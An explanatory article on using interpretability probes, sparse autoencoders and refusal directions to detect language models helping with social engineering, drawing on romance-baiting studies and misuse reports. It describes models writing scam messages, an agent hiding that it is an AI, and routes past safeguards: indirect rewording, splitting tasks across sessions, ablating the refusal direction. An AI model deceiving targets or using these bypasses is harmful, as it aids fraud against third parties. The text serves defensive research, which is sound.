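# Can interpretability detect when a language model is helping with social engineering?

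## Social engineering with a language model, and what can be read inside the model

Social engineering is deceiving or manipulating people into giving up money, information or access. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists several definitions in its glossary of security terms. The narrower ones cover tricking someone into revealing a password or similar secret, and a broader one adds fraud committed by "associating with the individual to gain confidence and trust".

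A large language model, a program that generates text by predicting it piece by piece, can write the messages used in social engineering. Companies that offer these models train them to refuse harmful requests and pass the text through filters, but a filter has little evidence to act on when each message looks harmless. Interpretability is the study of the computations inside a model. It may offer another way to detect help with social engineering, using the numbers that the model computes on the way to its output.

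Suppose a user asks a language model for friendly messages to send each morning to a widow who lives alone. The messages include questions about her garden and refer to her grandchildren by name, but contain nothing about money. The user has told nobody about the plan to bring up a fake investment in three weeks. This kind of scheme is often called romance baiting.

This case involves three parties. The user instructs the model, the model writes the text, and the target, the widow, receives it without ever interacting with the model. Much of the research on AI persuasion involves only two parties. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 participants, most of whom talked with a model about public policy, finance or health. The researchers wrote a covert goal into the model's system prompt, the standing instructions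 that precede a conversation, so the goal was part of the model's input while it tried to influence the person it was talking to. In the widow's case, the user has the covert goal and doesn't state it to the model.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Akbulut and colleagues define persuasion broadly, as any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. It includes rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons and leaves the target free to weigh them, and manipulation, which bypasses or weakens the target's ability to reason. Deception is manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief. The researchers exclude coercion because it takes away the target's options.

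Rational persuasion, manipulation and deception are easy to tell apart in clear cases. A charity persuades rationally when it publishes its accounts and uses them to support a request for donations. A man manipulates a friend when he tells her he will end the friendship unless she lends him money, even if he means it. A scammer deceives a target by sending an email that falsely claims to come from the target's bank.

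Definitions of manipulation and deception disagree about borderline cases. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body appeal to feeling and may add no information, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) observes that they are not obviously manipulative, which makes them a borderline case of acceptable persuasion. A surgeon who cites a 90% survival rate, knowing that "10% fatality rate" would put the patient off, is a borderline case of manipulation. The same encyclopedia's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives a borderline case of deception, in which Michael has no belief about whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is, and the bridge turns out to be dangerous. Michael has not deceived her under the traditional definition, which requires a deceiver to know or believe that the claim is false, but he has under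 an amended definition that requires only that he not believe it to be true. A model that writes sales copy for a fund it has never come across is roughly in Michael's position.

Detectors need labelled examples, so whoever labels the data has to decide which messages count as manipulative, and the detector is trained on that judgement. Philosophers do not agree on which psychological mechanisms make an influence manipulative. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) says that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice, since many exchanges contain both.

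Fraud is simpler in one respect, because it always involves a false belief. But the message itself may be true, since people can deceive with true statements, a practice philosophers call paltering. For example, Mary is asked whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend this week, and she replies that he has been ill for a fortnight. He has been ill, but she saw him last night. The morning messages to the widow assert almost nothing, since most of them are greetings and questions. A detector that looks for false sentences would find nothing to flag, even though the widow is wrong about who is writing and why.

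### Knowing and unwitting help

A model can lie when speaking as itself, for example by telling a user that it ran a test it skipped. Most interpretability work on deception focuses on this case. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) define strategic deception, the kind that worries them most, as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome.

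Writing a lie for somebody else differs from asserting one. Suppose the user types that the fund is fake, that the widow must not find out, and that the next message should get her to transfer her savings. If the model complies, it gives knowing help, because its context shows, or lets it infer, that the target is being deceived. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's model should behave, treats lying and helping a user deceive someone under separate headings. Its honesty rules cover only the model's own sincere assertions. A persuasive essay written on request breaks none of them, because both sides understand that it does not express the model's own view. Whether to help a user deceive a third person falls under the rules on avoiding harm. This separation describes intended conduct and proves nothing about the model's internals, but it gives a reason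 to suspect that whatever marks the model's own statements as false may well stay inactive while it drafts a falsehood for someone else to send. A detector of knowing help might do better to look for signs that the request is harmful or that the target is being misled.

In the original example, the model helps unwittingly because nothing in its context reveals the fraud. Anthropic lists being deceived into causing harm as one factor that affects how responsible its model is. Many philosophers make a similar distinction for people. They hold that someone who passes on a mistake in good faith has misled her listener without deceiving him.

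This last case sets a hard limit on detection. A model computes its activations, the internal numbers in question, only from its fixed weights and the text in its context. If a hospice volunteer and a fraudster type the same request, the activations match, apart from rounding noise, and so does every score derived from them. Only evidence from outside the conversation, such as the account's history, could separate the two. If their requests differ, the text may contain hints. A user who later asks how to raise the subject of savings "without sounding pushy" hints at a financial motive, and the model's help begins to change from unwitting to knowing. But an internal detector can pick up the hint only if the model represents it internally.

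A model may show no internal signal of deception even when the context makes the deception obvious. Smith and colleagues compare a poker player, who bluffs because of what the opponent will then believe, with a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play outside. The dog may have learned only that whining gets the door opened. Similarly, a model may continue a scam letter because it has learned how scam letters go, without representing what the reader will come to believe. They add that a prompt can change what the model itself treats as true. If a model is told that a fund is sound, it may repeat the claim without any internal activity that resembles lying.

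### Tokens, activations and the linear probe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers, usually several thousand. These lists then pass through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, has 32. Each layer adds to each list, partly using information from earlier tokens, and the final list at the last token determines which token is likely to come next. The lists for each token at each layer are called activations.

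Earlier tokens affect the activations of later ones, so the same words can have different activations in different contexts. Bajwa and Poesio (2026) used this to build their training data in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*. They gave Llama a system prompt that described the assistant as either honest or deceptive, a user question about a fact, and the start of an answer, such as "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". They took activations only from the unfinished answer, which was identical in both conditions. On facts held back from training, their best detectors separated the two conditions perfectly.

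A text monitor, meaning a classifier or second language model that judges the transcript, could also have separated them by looking at the system prompt, so context alone gives the internal approach no advantage. The internal approach might, however, detect an inference that the model has drawn but not written down. It also takes little extra compute because the model computes the activations anyway, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*.

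The usual detector is a linear probe. It takes the activations x at one layer and one token and returns

score = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here w holds one weight for every number in x. w·x multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the results, b shifts the total up or down, and the sigmoid function σ maps it to a score between 0 and 1. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the further x lies along that direction, the higher the score.

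Researchers learn w from labelled examples without changing the language model. The quickest method subtracts the average activations of the honest examples from those of the deceptive ones. Logistic regression adjusts w and b step by step to reduce a penalty. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which trains probes to detect falsehoods, gives the penalty for one example as log(1 + e^(−ys)), where s is the raw score before the sigmoid and y is +1 for a falsehood and −1 otherwise. A falsehood with a raw score of 1.5 has a penalty of 0.20, while an honest statement with the same score has a penalty of 1.70, so training lowers the honest statement's score. Training a probe does not take much data; Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, used roughly 100 examples per class to train probes for aspects of persuasion.

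The choice of layer matters as well. Bajwa and Poesio found deception easiest to detect at layer 12 of 32, and the stakes of a situation at layer 20. They suggest that properties that depend on a whole situation take more layers to form. If so, a probe for a fraud involving three people might have to use a fairly late layer.

A hypothetical model with only two activations per token is enough to show the arithmetic. In this invented data, the deceptive messages are at (1.5, 0.5) and (2.5, −0.5), and the honest ones are at (0, 0.5) and (0, 1.5). The averages are (2, 0) and (0, 1), so subtracting the honest average from the deceptive one gives w = (2, −1). Setting b = −1.5 gives the midpoint between the averages a score of 0.5. The results for four new messages follow.

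| Message | x | w·x + b | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake bank warning (deceptive) | (1.5, 0) | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| Friendly opening of a scam (deceptive) | (1, 1) | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| Fundraising letter (honest) | (1.25, 0) | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| Birthday note (honest) | (0.5, 1) | −1.5 | 0.18 |

A real message has many tokens and so yields many scores, which deployed probes combine in various ways, the simplest being an average.

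### Thresholds and error rates

To act on a score, an operator needs a threshold above which the system flags a message. At a threshold of 0.5, the probe in the example flags the bank warning but misses the friendly opening, so its true positive rate, the share of harmful cases it flags, is one half. It also flags the fundraising letter, one of the two honest messages, so its false positive rate, the share of harmless cases it flags, is also one half. The letter is a hard negative, a harmless case that closely resembles a harmful one. At a threshold of 0.8, the probe no longer flags the letter. At 0.3, it flags the friendly opening but also the letter. No threshold gets all four messages right.

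Researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), a single figure that does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. The example has four pairs of one harmful and one harmless message. The bank warning scores higher than both honest messages, and the friendly opening scores higher than only the birthday note. The harmful message therefore scores higher in three of the four pairs, giving an AUROC of 0.75.

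AUROC measures only ranking, so a probe with a good AUROC can still have a threshold that works badly in use. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that a threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another, and that on an independent set its probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful. False positives at that rate would be a heavy burden on people who write honest appeals for money.

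The ranking can also get much worse under distribution shift, when a detector is used on data that differs from its training data. Bajwa and Poesio tested their deception probes on two unfamiliar sets. In the first, as in the training data, honest and deceptive answers had identical wording and only the background story made some of them deceptive; the best probe scored 0.992. In the second, characters with a motive to lie gave answers that differed in wording, and the best probe scored 0.706. An earlier probe on a much larger model had scored 0.964 on the second set, so model size may account for part of the drop. The morning messages to the widow resemble the first set, because their wording would be the same whether or not the sender were honest. But the probe's signal in that set came from the background story, and in the widow's case that story never enters the model's context.

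### Features without labels, and tests of cause

A probe can find only what someone has labeled, but a sparse autoencoder, a second and much simpler network, works without labels. It rewrites each list of activations as a sum, x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where each d is a direction from a large dictionary and each f is the strength of that direction. Training adjusts the dictionary so that the sums closely reproduce the original activations while nearly all the f's are zero for any given token. Researchers look at the texts on which each resulting direction, called a feature, is active and guess at its meaning, such as flattery or talk of bank transfers. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) uses a dictionary of 16,384 features for Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Its sums have an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with the real activations, where 1 would mean the same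 direction. The paper also cites earlier comparisons in which such features did not consistently improve on ordinary probes.

Neither method shows by itself that the model uses what the researcher has found. Researchers can test this by steering, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs and watching what changes. In the two-dimensional example, adding w to the average honest message moves it from (0, 1) to (2, 0), which is the average deceptive message. Bajwa and Poesio scaled all their directions this way, so that one unit of steering covered the whole gap between the classes. The directions from subtracted averages did shift the model's answer when they asked it, yes or no, whether the assistant in a dialogue had been deceptive, but the replies the model then wrote hardly changed. In the role-play scenarios, steering changed another model's rating of how deceptive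 the replies were by at most 1.3 points on a ten-point scale. Logistic regression gave the best detector across the two unfamiliar sets combined, but the weaker steering direction.

Tiwari and colleagues ran the reverse test, removing features. They decomposed a published truth probe into sparse-autoencoder features, then compared the 100 features most aligned with the probe to the 100 to which Gemma's True-or-False answers were most sensitive. Twelve features were on both lists. Removing shared features flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing random features flipped 1%. Removing features that belonged only to the probe flipped 6%, though it did disturb the probe's score.

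Some of this is tolerable in a monitor, which only has to rank fraudulent help above honest help and does not need to change the model's behaviour. But if the leftover features track phrasing that happened to accompany deception in the training data, a fraudster could lower the score by rewording the request and still get the same help.

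## What records of real misuse show, and what message filters missed

Scam workers mostly use language models for routine writing, such as polishing a draft, translating it or replying to the target's last message. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of this work. Between 2022 and 2025, the team interviewed five victims and 145 people who had worked in romance-baiting operations in Southeast Asia. Of the workers, 115 were low-level scammers, most of whom had survived human trafficking, and the other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. The interviewers took notes but made no recordings, to protect the interviewees, so nobody outside the team can check the testimony against the original conversations.

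Syndicates divide the work into three stages, which the researchers call Hook, Line and Sinker. In the Hook stage, workers message large numbers of strangers and select those who respond and seem to have money. In the Line stage, they spend weeks or months building trust. In the Sinker stage, senior staff take over and persuade the target to pay into a fake investment platform. Of the roughly 300 staff in one division in Myanmar, 87% worked on Hook and Line. The 87% figure comes from that division alone, although the researchers' abstract presents it as the share of all scam labour that consists of routine conversation. Other compounds may divide their staff differently.

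This division of labour spreads the evidence of the scam across different workers. A worker who asks a model for a friendly good-morning message has no reason to mention investments, because someone else will bring them up weeks later. Unlike the user in the widow's example, who kept the plan from the model, a worker in a compound may not know the plan in any detail. One worker told the researchers, "I do not know how they cheat the money". If nothing else in the context reveals the scheme, the model's help is unwitting.

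In late 2024 the researchers also began asking about AI. All 34 insiders they interviewed from then on reported daily use of ChatGPT, and 30 said workers reached it through a virtual private network, which hides a user's location. At least three quarters reported its use for polishing, translating and drafting replies. Fewer than 35% reported experiments with automation, such as having one worker use a model to answer several targets at once. Insiders said trafficked labour still cost less than paying for automated access to a model, and the researchers heard of no operation in which a model ran the whole Line stage by itself.

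The routine tasks differ in how much context they reveal. A request to make one sentence sound warmer reveals almost none, but when a worker pastes in the whole chat and asks for the next reply, the model and any monitor have access to weeks of conversation.

The Associated Press investigation *How global scammers in Myanmar use US tech to fleece people* (2026) gives a sense of the scale of these scams. Traffickers took Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil to a scam centre in Myanmar, where he posed as a 28-year-old woman from Singapore. He said he chatted with more than 100 people in a typical shift. Records he smuggled out cover about 50,000 targets in at least 17 countries over one month.

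Koorimannil worked with specialised software built on American AI models. A companion piece, the Associated Press' *Takeaways from AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation into how US tech is abused*, describes two such software suites, in which ChatGPT was the most prominent model, alongside Google's Gemini and others. Scammers used the software to work across dozens of languages, generate automatic replies and develop believable characters, and their managers used it to track each worker's performance. The reporters analysed the software with C4ADS, a security nonprofit, whose own report, *Deceptive by Design* (2026), adds Claude to the list of models and describes the companies behind such tools as opaque. The AI provider's direct customer is therefore probably the software company, and one account may carry requests from many workers. Some requests may even come from honest businesses, since the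 software also has legitimate uses.

### A week of conversation with a hidden model

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether a model could build trust on its own. For seven days, 22 people chatted over WhatsApp with two partners they believed were human. One was a person with six hours of training. The other was an agent, a program that repeatedly calls a language model to carry out a task, running mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both followed an agenda based on scam playbooks but kept the relationship platonic. On the last day, each asked the participant to install a harmless app. The agent succeeded with about ten participants (46%) and the human with about four (18%).

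Participants also trusted the agent more, according to an overall score from several questionnaires. If the two partners had earned equal trust, a gap at least this large would occur about seven times in a thousand (p = 0.007). The gap was clearest for emotional trust. Chance could plausibly explain the gaps for reliability (p = 0.076) and for trust in online communication (p = 0.085).

The comparison with human scammers is weak. The researchers acknowledge that their human partners had neither months of practice nor the desperation of forced workers. The human recommended a puzzle app and the agent a productivity app, each with a different pretext, so the two requests may not have been equally appealing. Participants came mainly from a university community and had to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, whereas a real target can stop replying. They also knew they were in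 a study, and the partners introduced themselves as part of the study team, so participants had some reason to think a suggested app was safe. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out.

Installing an app is also weak evidence that someone would hand over savings, and the researchers do not treat their compliance rates as predictions of financial loss. The disguise was imperfect too. When told that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants picked the right one, which the researchers attributed to hindsight. The safest conclusion is that a model available in 2025 could keep up a friendship for a week with people who did not know it was an AI. That is already a problem for a filter, because almost everything the agent wrote that week was friendly conversation.

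The agent's instructions told it to conceal that it was an AI. To test how reliably models would comply, the researchers gave the same instructions to three models in use in 2025: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They asked each model five questions, such as whether it was a bot, and repeated each question 20 times in separate sessions. No model admitted to being an AI in any of the 300 attempts. The result applies only to those models and that set of instructions, and newer models may behave differently.

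The next section discusses how training leads models to comply. The instruction to hide that it is an AI is in the model's context, so the model has information about this particular deception that a probe might detect. But developers of games and companion apps write similar instructions for characters whose users know they are talking to software. These characters are hard negatives for any detector, because they differ from the harmful cases in what the user believes.

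### Why the filters caught tax scams and missed courtship

Gressel and colleagues then ran three widely available filters on scam conversations. Meta's Llama Guard 3 is a language model that sorts text into categories of harm, including non-violent crime. OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective API mainly target toxic or other harmful speech. Developers can use all three to screen the inputs and outputs of their products.

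The researchers could not ethically send real victims' chats to outside companies, so they had GPT-4.1 write 250 dialogues each for romance baiting, tax scams, e-commerce scams, and regular chats, which served as a control. The romance-baiting dialogues covered seven days, with 30 to 50 turns a day, and included only the Hook and Line stages. GPT-4.1 checked that the dialogues had the expected features, and three experts on these scams reviewed a random 40% of them. The tax scams were short and threatening. In the e-commerce scams, the scammer pretended to have paid too much and pressed the other person to return the difference.

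Each filter scored one turn at a time, and a dialogue counted as flagged if any of its turns was flagged. The table shows the share of dialogues each filter flagged.

| Dialogues (250 of each) | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI Moderation API | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| E-commerce scam | 75.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Romance baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Regular chats | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

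The researchers read the flagged dialogues in the romance-baiting row and judged every flag from all three filters to be a false alarm, including OpenAI's flags on 47 of the 250 dialogues. In one dialogue, a speaker fondly teased the other about being awkward, and OpenAI's filter classed the message as harassment. The dialogue was part of a scam, but the flagged message was neither harassment nor fraud, so a moderator who reviewed it would see a harmless joke and dismiss the flag.

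The researchers list these errors as a "false positive rate" of 100%, meaning that all of the flags were mistaken. The term usually refers to the share of harmless dialogues that are flagged, but every dialogue in this row was a scam. By the researchers' measure, only 2.65% of Llama Guard's flags on the e-commerce scams were mistaken.

OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8% of the romance-baiting dialogues and only 0.4% of the regular chats, so its flags might happen to carry some information about fraud, but length could account for part of the gap. A romance-baiting dialogue had between 210 and 350 turns, so a filter that wrongly flagged one turn in every 1,000 to 1,700, at random, would flag 18.8% of such dialogues. If the regular chats were shorter, they offered fewer chances for an error. Flirting could also account for part of the gap, because the controls were neutral conversations rather than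 honest courtships, and the test cannot show whether the filter was reacting to fraud or to affection.

Llama Guard's results are the most informative of the three. OpenAI's filter and Perspective flagged no tax or e-commerce scams, so we can't learn anything specific to romance baiting from their failure to detect it. Llama Guard caught nearly all the tax scams, with their threats and urgent demands, but did not correctly flag any of the romance-baiting dialogues. It could evidently recognise fraud when single messages contained the usual signs. The Hook and Line stages contain few such signs, and a filter that scores each turn separately cannot combine weak hints from different days.

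None of the three filters read the whole conversation at once. A text monitor could, and it might detect a pattern spread over 300 turns; a later section covers that approach. The researchers also did not train a probe on any model's activations. They scored finished dialogues between scammer and target, but a compound worker's actual request may be a pasted draft with an instruction to translate it. The filters were products that companies offer to developers, and they may differ from the systems those companies use to police their own accounts.

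### How investigators found the operations

The companies that run these models have still shut down many operations. Their investigators relied on the content of conversations, the behaviour of accounts, the technical infrastructure behind the accounts and outside tips, in a mix that varied by case.

The largest scam case comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human, although about three in four profiles belonged to characters run by Claude. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 of these characters sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people. The studio made its money by charging users to keep chatting, not through fake investments, and gig workers handled the live video calls that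 Claude could not. The compound insiders interviewed in 2024 and 2025 had not seen a model conduct a long courtship alone, but a year later this studio had automated thousands of romantic conversations.

According to Anthropic, the system prompt read like that of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and the deception was "not visible from inside any exchange". The prompt did instruct the characters never to reveal that they were automated, but a legitimate companion app might include the same line. How the studio advertised its apps would have settled the matter, but that information was not in the conversation. Both a probe and a text monitor that read the whole chat would have had difficulty detecting the deception for the same reason.

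The case also offers weak support for examining the model's internals. In a small number of sampled exchanges, some with users who had disclosed serious illness or acute distress, the model's written reasoning identified the harm, but the model kept helping in character. A text monitor with access to that reasoning could have caught this without interpretability, and the case does not show whether the model also made such inferences without writing them down.

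Anthropic does not explain what first drew attention to the studio. It reports that most of the accounts belonged to Chinese proxy networks, which disguise where traffic comes from, and that Anthropic's general measures against account abuse often disrupt such networks. The studio had also used Claude to build the apps, and the studio's developer documentation described a component that switched on only while an app store was reviewing the app. An intent to deceive that was hidden in the chats was therefore visible in the studio's technical work.

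In account-level detection, investigators compare where traffic comes from, how users registered and paid, and whether supposedly separate accounts repeat the same instructions. They can catch a fraudster even when every message is harmless. Such outside evidence could also distinguish the fraudster from a hospice volunteer who types an identical request.

It also helps against users who break a harmful job into harmless pieces. In one of Anthropic's surveillance cases, an Iranian operator used free accounts under 16 organisations to build phishing pages and malware. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less consistently when the operator spread small tasks over many sessions.

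Account evidence also has limits. Banning someone for using a proxy network shows that they evaded regional limits, but it does not show that they committed fraud. The same networks also serve other kinds of customers, including Chinese AI companies that were copying Claude's abilities. A fraudster with one ordinary account in a permitted country would leave investigators much less evidence. Banned users can also return. In a case involving a platform for biology researchers, the operator regained access within days.

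Content played a larger part in Anthropic's nine cases of influence operations, which are covert efforts to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind them. The operators often typed their aims into the conversation. A man in Bangladesh generated invented news with a program called "fake_news_3.py" and wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". A Kenyan operator asked for batches of 50 political posts meant to look like spontaneous opinions from the public. In the case closest to ordinary social engineering, members of an Iranian opposition network had Claude study about 8,400 posts by a real activist, told Claude it was now that person, and used it to chat with the activist's contacts. Claude gave all of this help knowingly, and any monitor could have read the evidence in the text.

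Even so, stated aims are not always reliable evidence. The Kenyan operator used the same template to advertise shops, so a detector that learned the template would flag ordinary advertising as well as political content. When Claude refused some requests from a company selling election manipulation in Malaysia, the user negotiated milder wording and continued the work.

Two of the nine influence cases began with outside tips. One came from INPACT, a group whose All Eyes on Wagner project had investigated a Russian-backed radio station in the Central African Republic, and the other from OpenAI. Anthropic credits its own detections or investigations for the remaining seven. In some of these, infrastructure gave investigators more evidence. For example, a French advertising agency ran about 70 fake news sites that looked independent, but investigators noticed that the sites shared hosting and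 had published nearly identical articles within three minutes of one another.

Outside tips play a larger role in OpenAI's scam cases. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), published on 31 July, describes a network in Cambodia that the company began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp. Its members used ChatGPT to create dating profiles and fake investment experts, write and translate messages, and produce images of forged documents and trading screens. The messages included promises of guaranteed returns and requests for secrecy, so at least some of them were more suspicious than an ordinary greeting. Some users also had ChatGPT help with office work, including records of employees' debts and fines, and a few conversations referred to apparent detention and escape attempts. Linking an affectionate message to those records gives an investigator far stronger evidence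 than the message alone. OpenAI estimates that the network may have been in contact with hundreds of targets but could not verify the losses that users mentioned.

In a similar earlier case, OpenAI (2025) banned accounts that translated short comments between Urdu and English for a fake-job scam, after a tip from Meta, which owns WhatsApp. Messaging companies are well placed to give such tips because they can receive complaints from targets, who have no contact with the AI provider and may not know that a model wrote the messages. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes another Cambodian network, which combined prompts typed by hand with an automated chatbot to run a fake dating agency aimed at young men in Indonesia. When a chatbot talks to targets directly, their replies enter the model's context and give a detector more evidence than it gets when a worker asks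 only for a translation.

OpenAI banned three accounts that had supported online scams, based on evidence from Associated Press reporters, the news agency reported. The company had evidently left the accounts open until then. The reporters worked from tens of thousands of leaked files and interviewed 58 victims and three dozen current and former scammers.

The disclosed cases include only misuse that somebody caught. Anthropic also says that it selected its most notable and novel cases and that they are not typical misuse. Counting them therefore cannot show what share of scams investigators find, or what kind of evidence would expose the rest. A careful fraudster with an ordinary account, harmless requests and a target who never complains would not appear among them. The interviews by Gressel and colleagues partly avoid this problem because they began with scammers rather than banned accounts.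 All 34 insiders reported using ChatGPT daily, which suggests that misuse extends well beyond the networks that companies have described, although the interviews were also limited to people whom researchers could safely reach.

In these scam and influence cases, neither company attributes the detection to a signal from inside the model. Anthropic uses the phrase "internal detections" for some of them, which could cover anything from a keyword rule to a probe. Caught cases are also the most convenient source of labelled examples for training a new detector. A probe trained on them would learn most about the schemes that existing methods already find and least about quiet ones, like the messages to the widow.

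## What refusal training does, and where it stops

Besides putting filters around a model, companies train the model itself to refuse some requests. This happens after pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection. Pang, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Paladin*, describe the usual methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the company collects requests together with the answers it wants, and for harmful requests the wanted answer is a refusal. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce a penalty,

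penalty = −Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where x is the request and yₜ is the token at position t of the wanted answer. The penalty falls as each of those tokens becomes more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a reward model scores them, and training raises the average score without letting the model drift too far from the version it started as.

In refusal training, a person or a program has to decide from the text of a request whether the model should refuse it. This is easy when a user asks for a phishing email, a fraudulent message that tricks people into giving up secrets or clicking a harmful link. But when a user asks for a warm message to someone they met last week, a sensible labeller labels the request as one to answer, and is nearly always right.

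Better labels would not help much. Suppose the training data held 1,000 identical copies of the request for a warm message, one of them from a fraudster, and an all-knowing labeller marked only that one for refusal. If p is the share of copies marked for refusal and q is the model's probability of refusing, the average penalty is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q), which is smallest when q = p. Here p is 1/1,000, so the model would learn to refuse one such request in 1,000 at random, and the fraudster would be no more likely to be refused than anyone else.

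Refusal training can only teach a model to refuse when the context contains a sign it can recognise, such as a named crime or an intended victim. When there is no such sign, the same training rewards the model for doing what the user or operator asked. This probably helps explain why no model in Gressel and colleagues' disclosure test admitted to being an AI.

### How often models write scam messages on request

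*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) reports the most direct recent test of phishing requests. Heiding and Lermen sent 40 prompts to each of six models: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick. The prompts came in four groups of ten: open requests for phishing, requests with a false professional justification, requests claiming that the safeguards were off, and requests that mentioned no criminal purpose. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged the replies and counted a phishing message as compliance even when it came with a disclaimer.

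GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 complied least. Each of the other four models complied with at least 70% of the prompts in one or more groups. Each group had ten prompts, so an observed rate of 70% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 89%. The researchers sent each prompt once, but a scammer who gets a refusal can try again. The companies have since released newer models, so the rates describe models available in 2025.

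The requests with no stated purpose measure something different from the rest. Someone who really is in trouble might ask a model for help writing an urgent appeal to a relative for money, and the test would count the model's help as a safeguard failure. Even when the user is a fraudster, the model may help without detecting the fraud.

Heiding and Lermen also sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers, of whom 12 clicked a link. The researchers call these people compromised, although the study recorded only the click. Reuters reporters working with Heiding ran a less formal test on six chatbots, described in Carrier Management (2025). Grok wrote a malicious email for a reporter, though it warned against using it in the real world. The other five mostly refused, yet the article describes the training as often ineffective.

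A much larger experiment isolates the effect of wording. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) took 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks, covering many kinds of harm besides fraud, and prepared indirect, direct and blunt versions of each. Language models and human annotators checked that the intent stayed the same. Karne then sampled eight replies to each version from Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open Google model released in 2026, and counted a request as answered if at least one reply complied. Gemma answered 12 of the blunt requests (1.9%), 71 of the direct ones (11%) and 340 of the indirect ones (53%).

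Gemma refused 344 requests in their blunt form but answered them in an indirect one. To check whether the indirect requests were just milder ones that Gemma was right to answer, Karne had two graders judge the answers against the original request. For 297 of the 344 (86%), both graders rated at least one answer harmful.

### Harmfulness and refusal inside the model

In 2024, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, traced refusal to one direction in a model's activations. They subtracted the average activations for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones and scaled the result to length 1, which gives a direction r. They then removed that direction at every layer and every token:

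x′ = x − (r·x)r.

In a model with only two activations, r might be (0.6, 0.8) and x might be (2, 1). Then r·x is 2 and x′ is (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along r. The chat models tested had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions, but removing this component from their activations took away most of their ability to refuse. Adding r to the activations made the models refuse harmless instructions.

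Later work suggests that a single direction does not fully account for refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found several directions that drive refusal independently of one another. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) computes a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. Refusals on safety grounds resembled one another more than they resembled refusals of unclear or impossible tasks. But steering with any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and wrongly refusing harmless ones.

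A refusal direction is of limited use to a monitor, because the cases that matter are the ones in which the model did not refuse. The monitor needs a sign of harm that remains when the model complies. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for one by comparing activations at the last token of the user's instruction with activations at the end of the fixed markers that follow it and close the user's turn. They chose these positions because models refused far fewer harmful instructions without those markers, which suggested that refusal forms at the markers.

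They sorted instructions into four groups: refused harmful, accepted harmless, accepted harmful and refused harmless. They used the activations from the first two groups, where the model behaved as intended, as reference clusters, and checked which cluster the other two groups were closer to. At the last token of the instruction, accepted harmful instructions tended to lie near the refused harmful ones. At the later position, they lay near the accepted harmless ones. Refused harmless instructions showed the reverse pattern. The earlier position thus seemed to encode harmfulness, and the later one the decision to refuse.

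Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from the earlier position. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1, where 0 means a right angle. Steering with either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so the researchers needed another test to distinguish the two. They described a harmless request, such as one about making a cake, and asked the model whether the request could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. The model normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction generally changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

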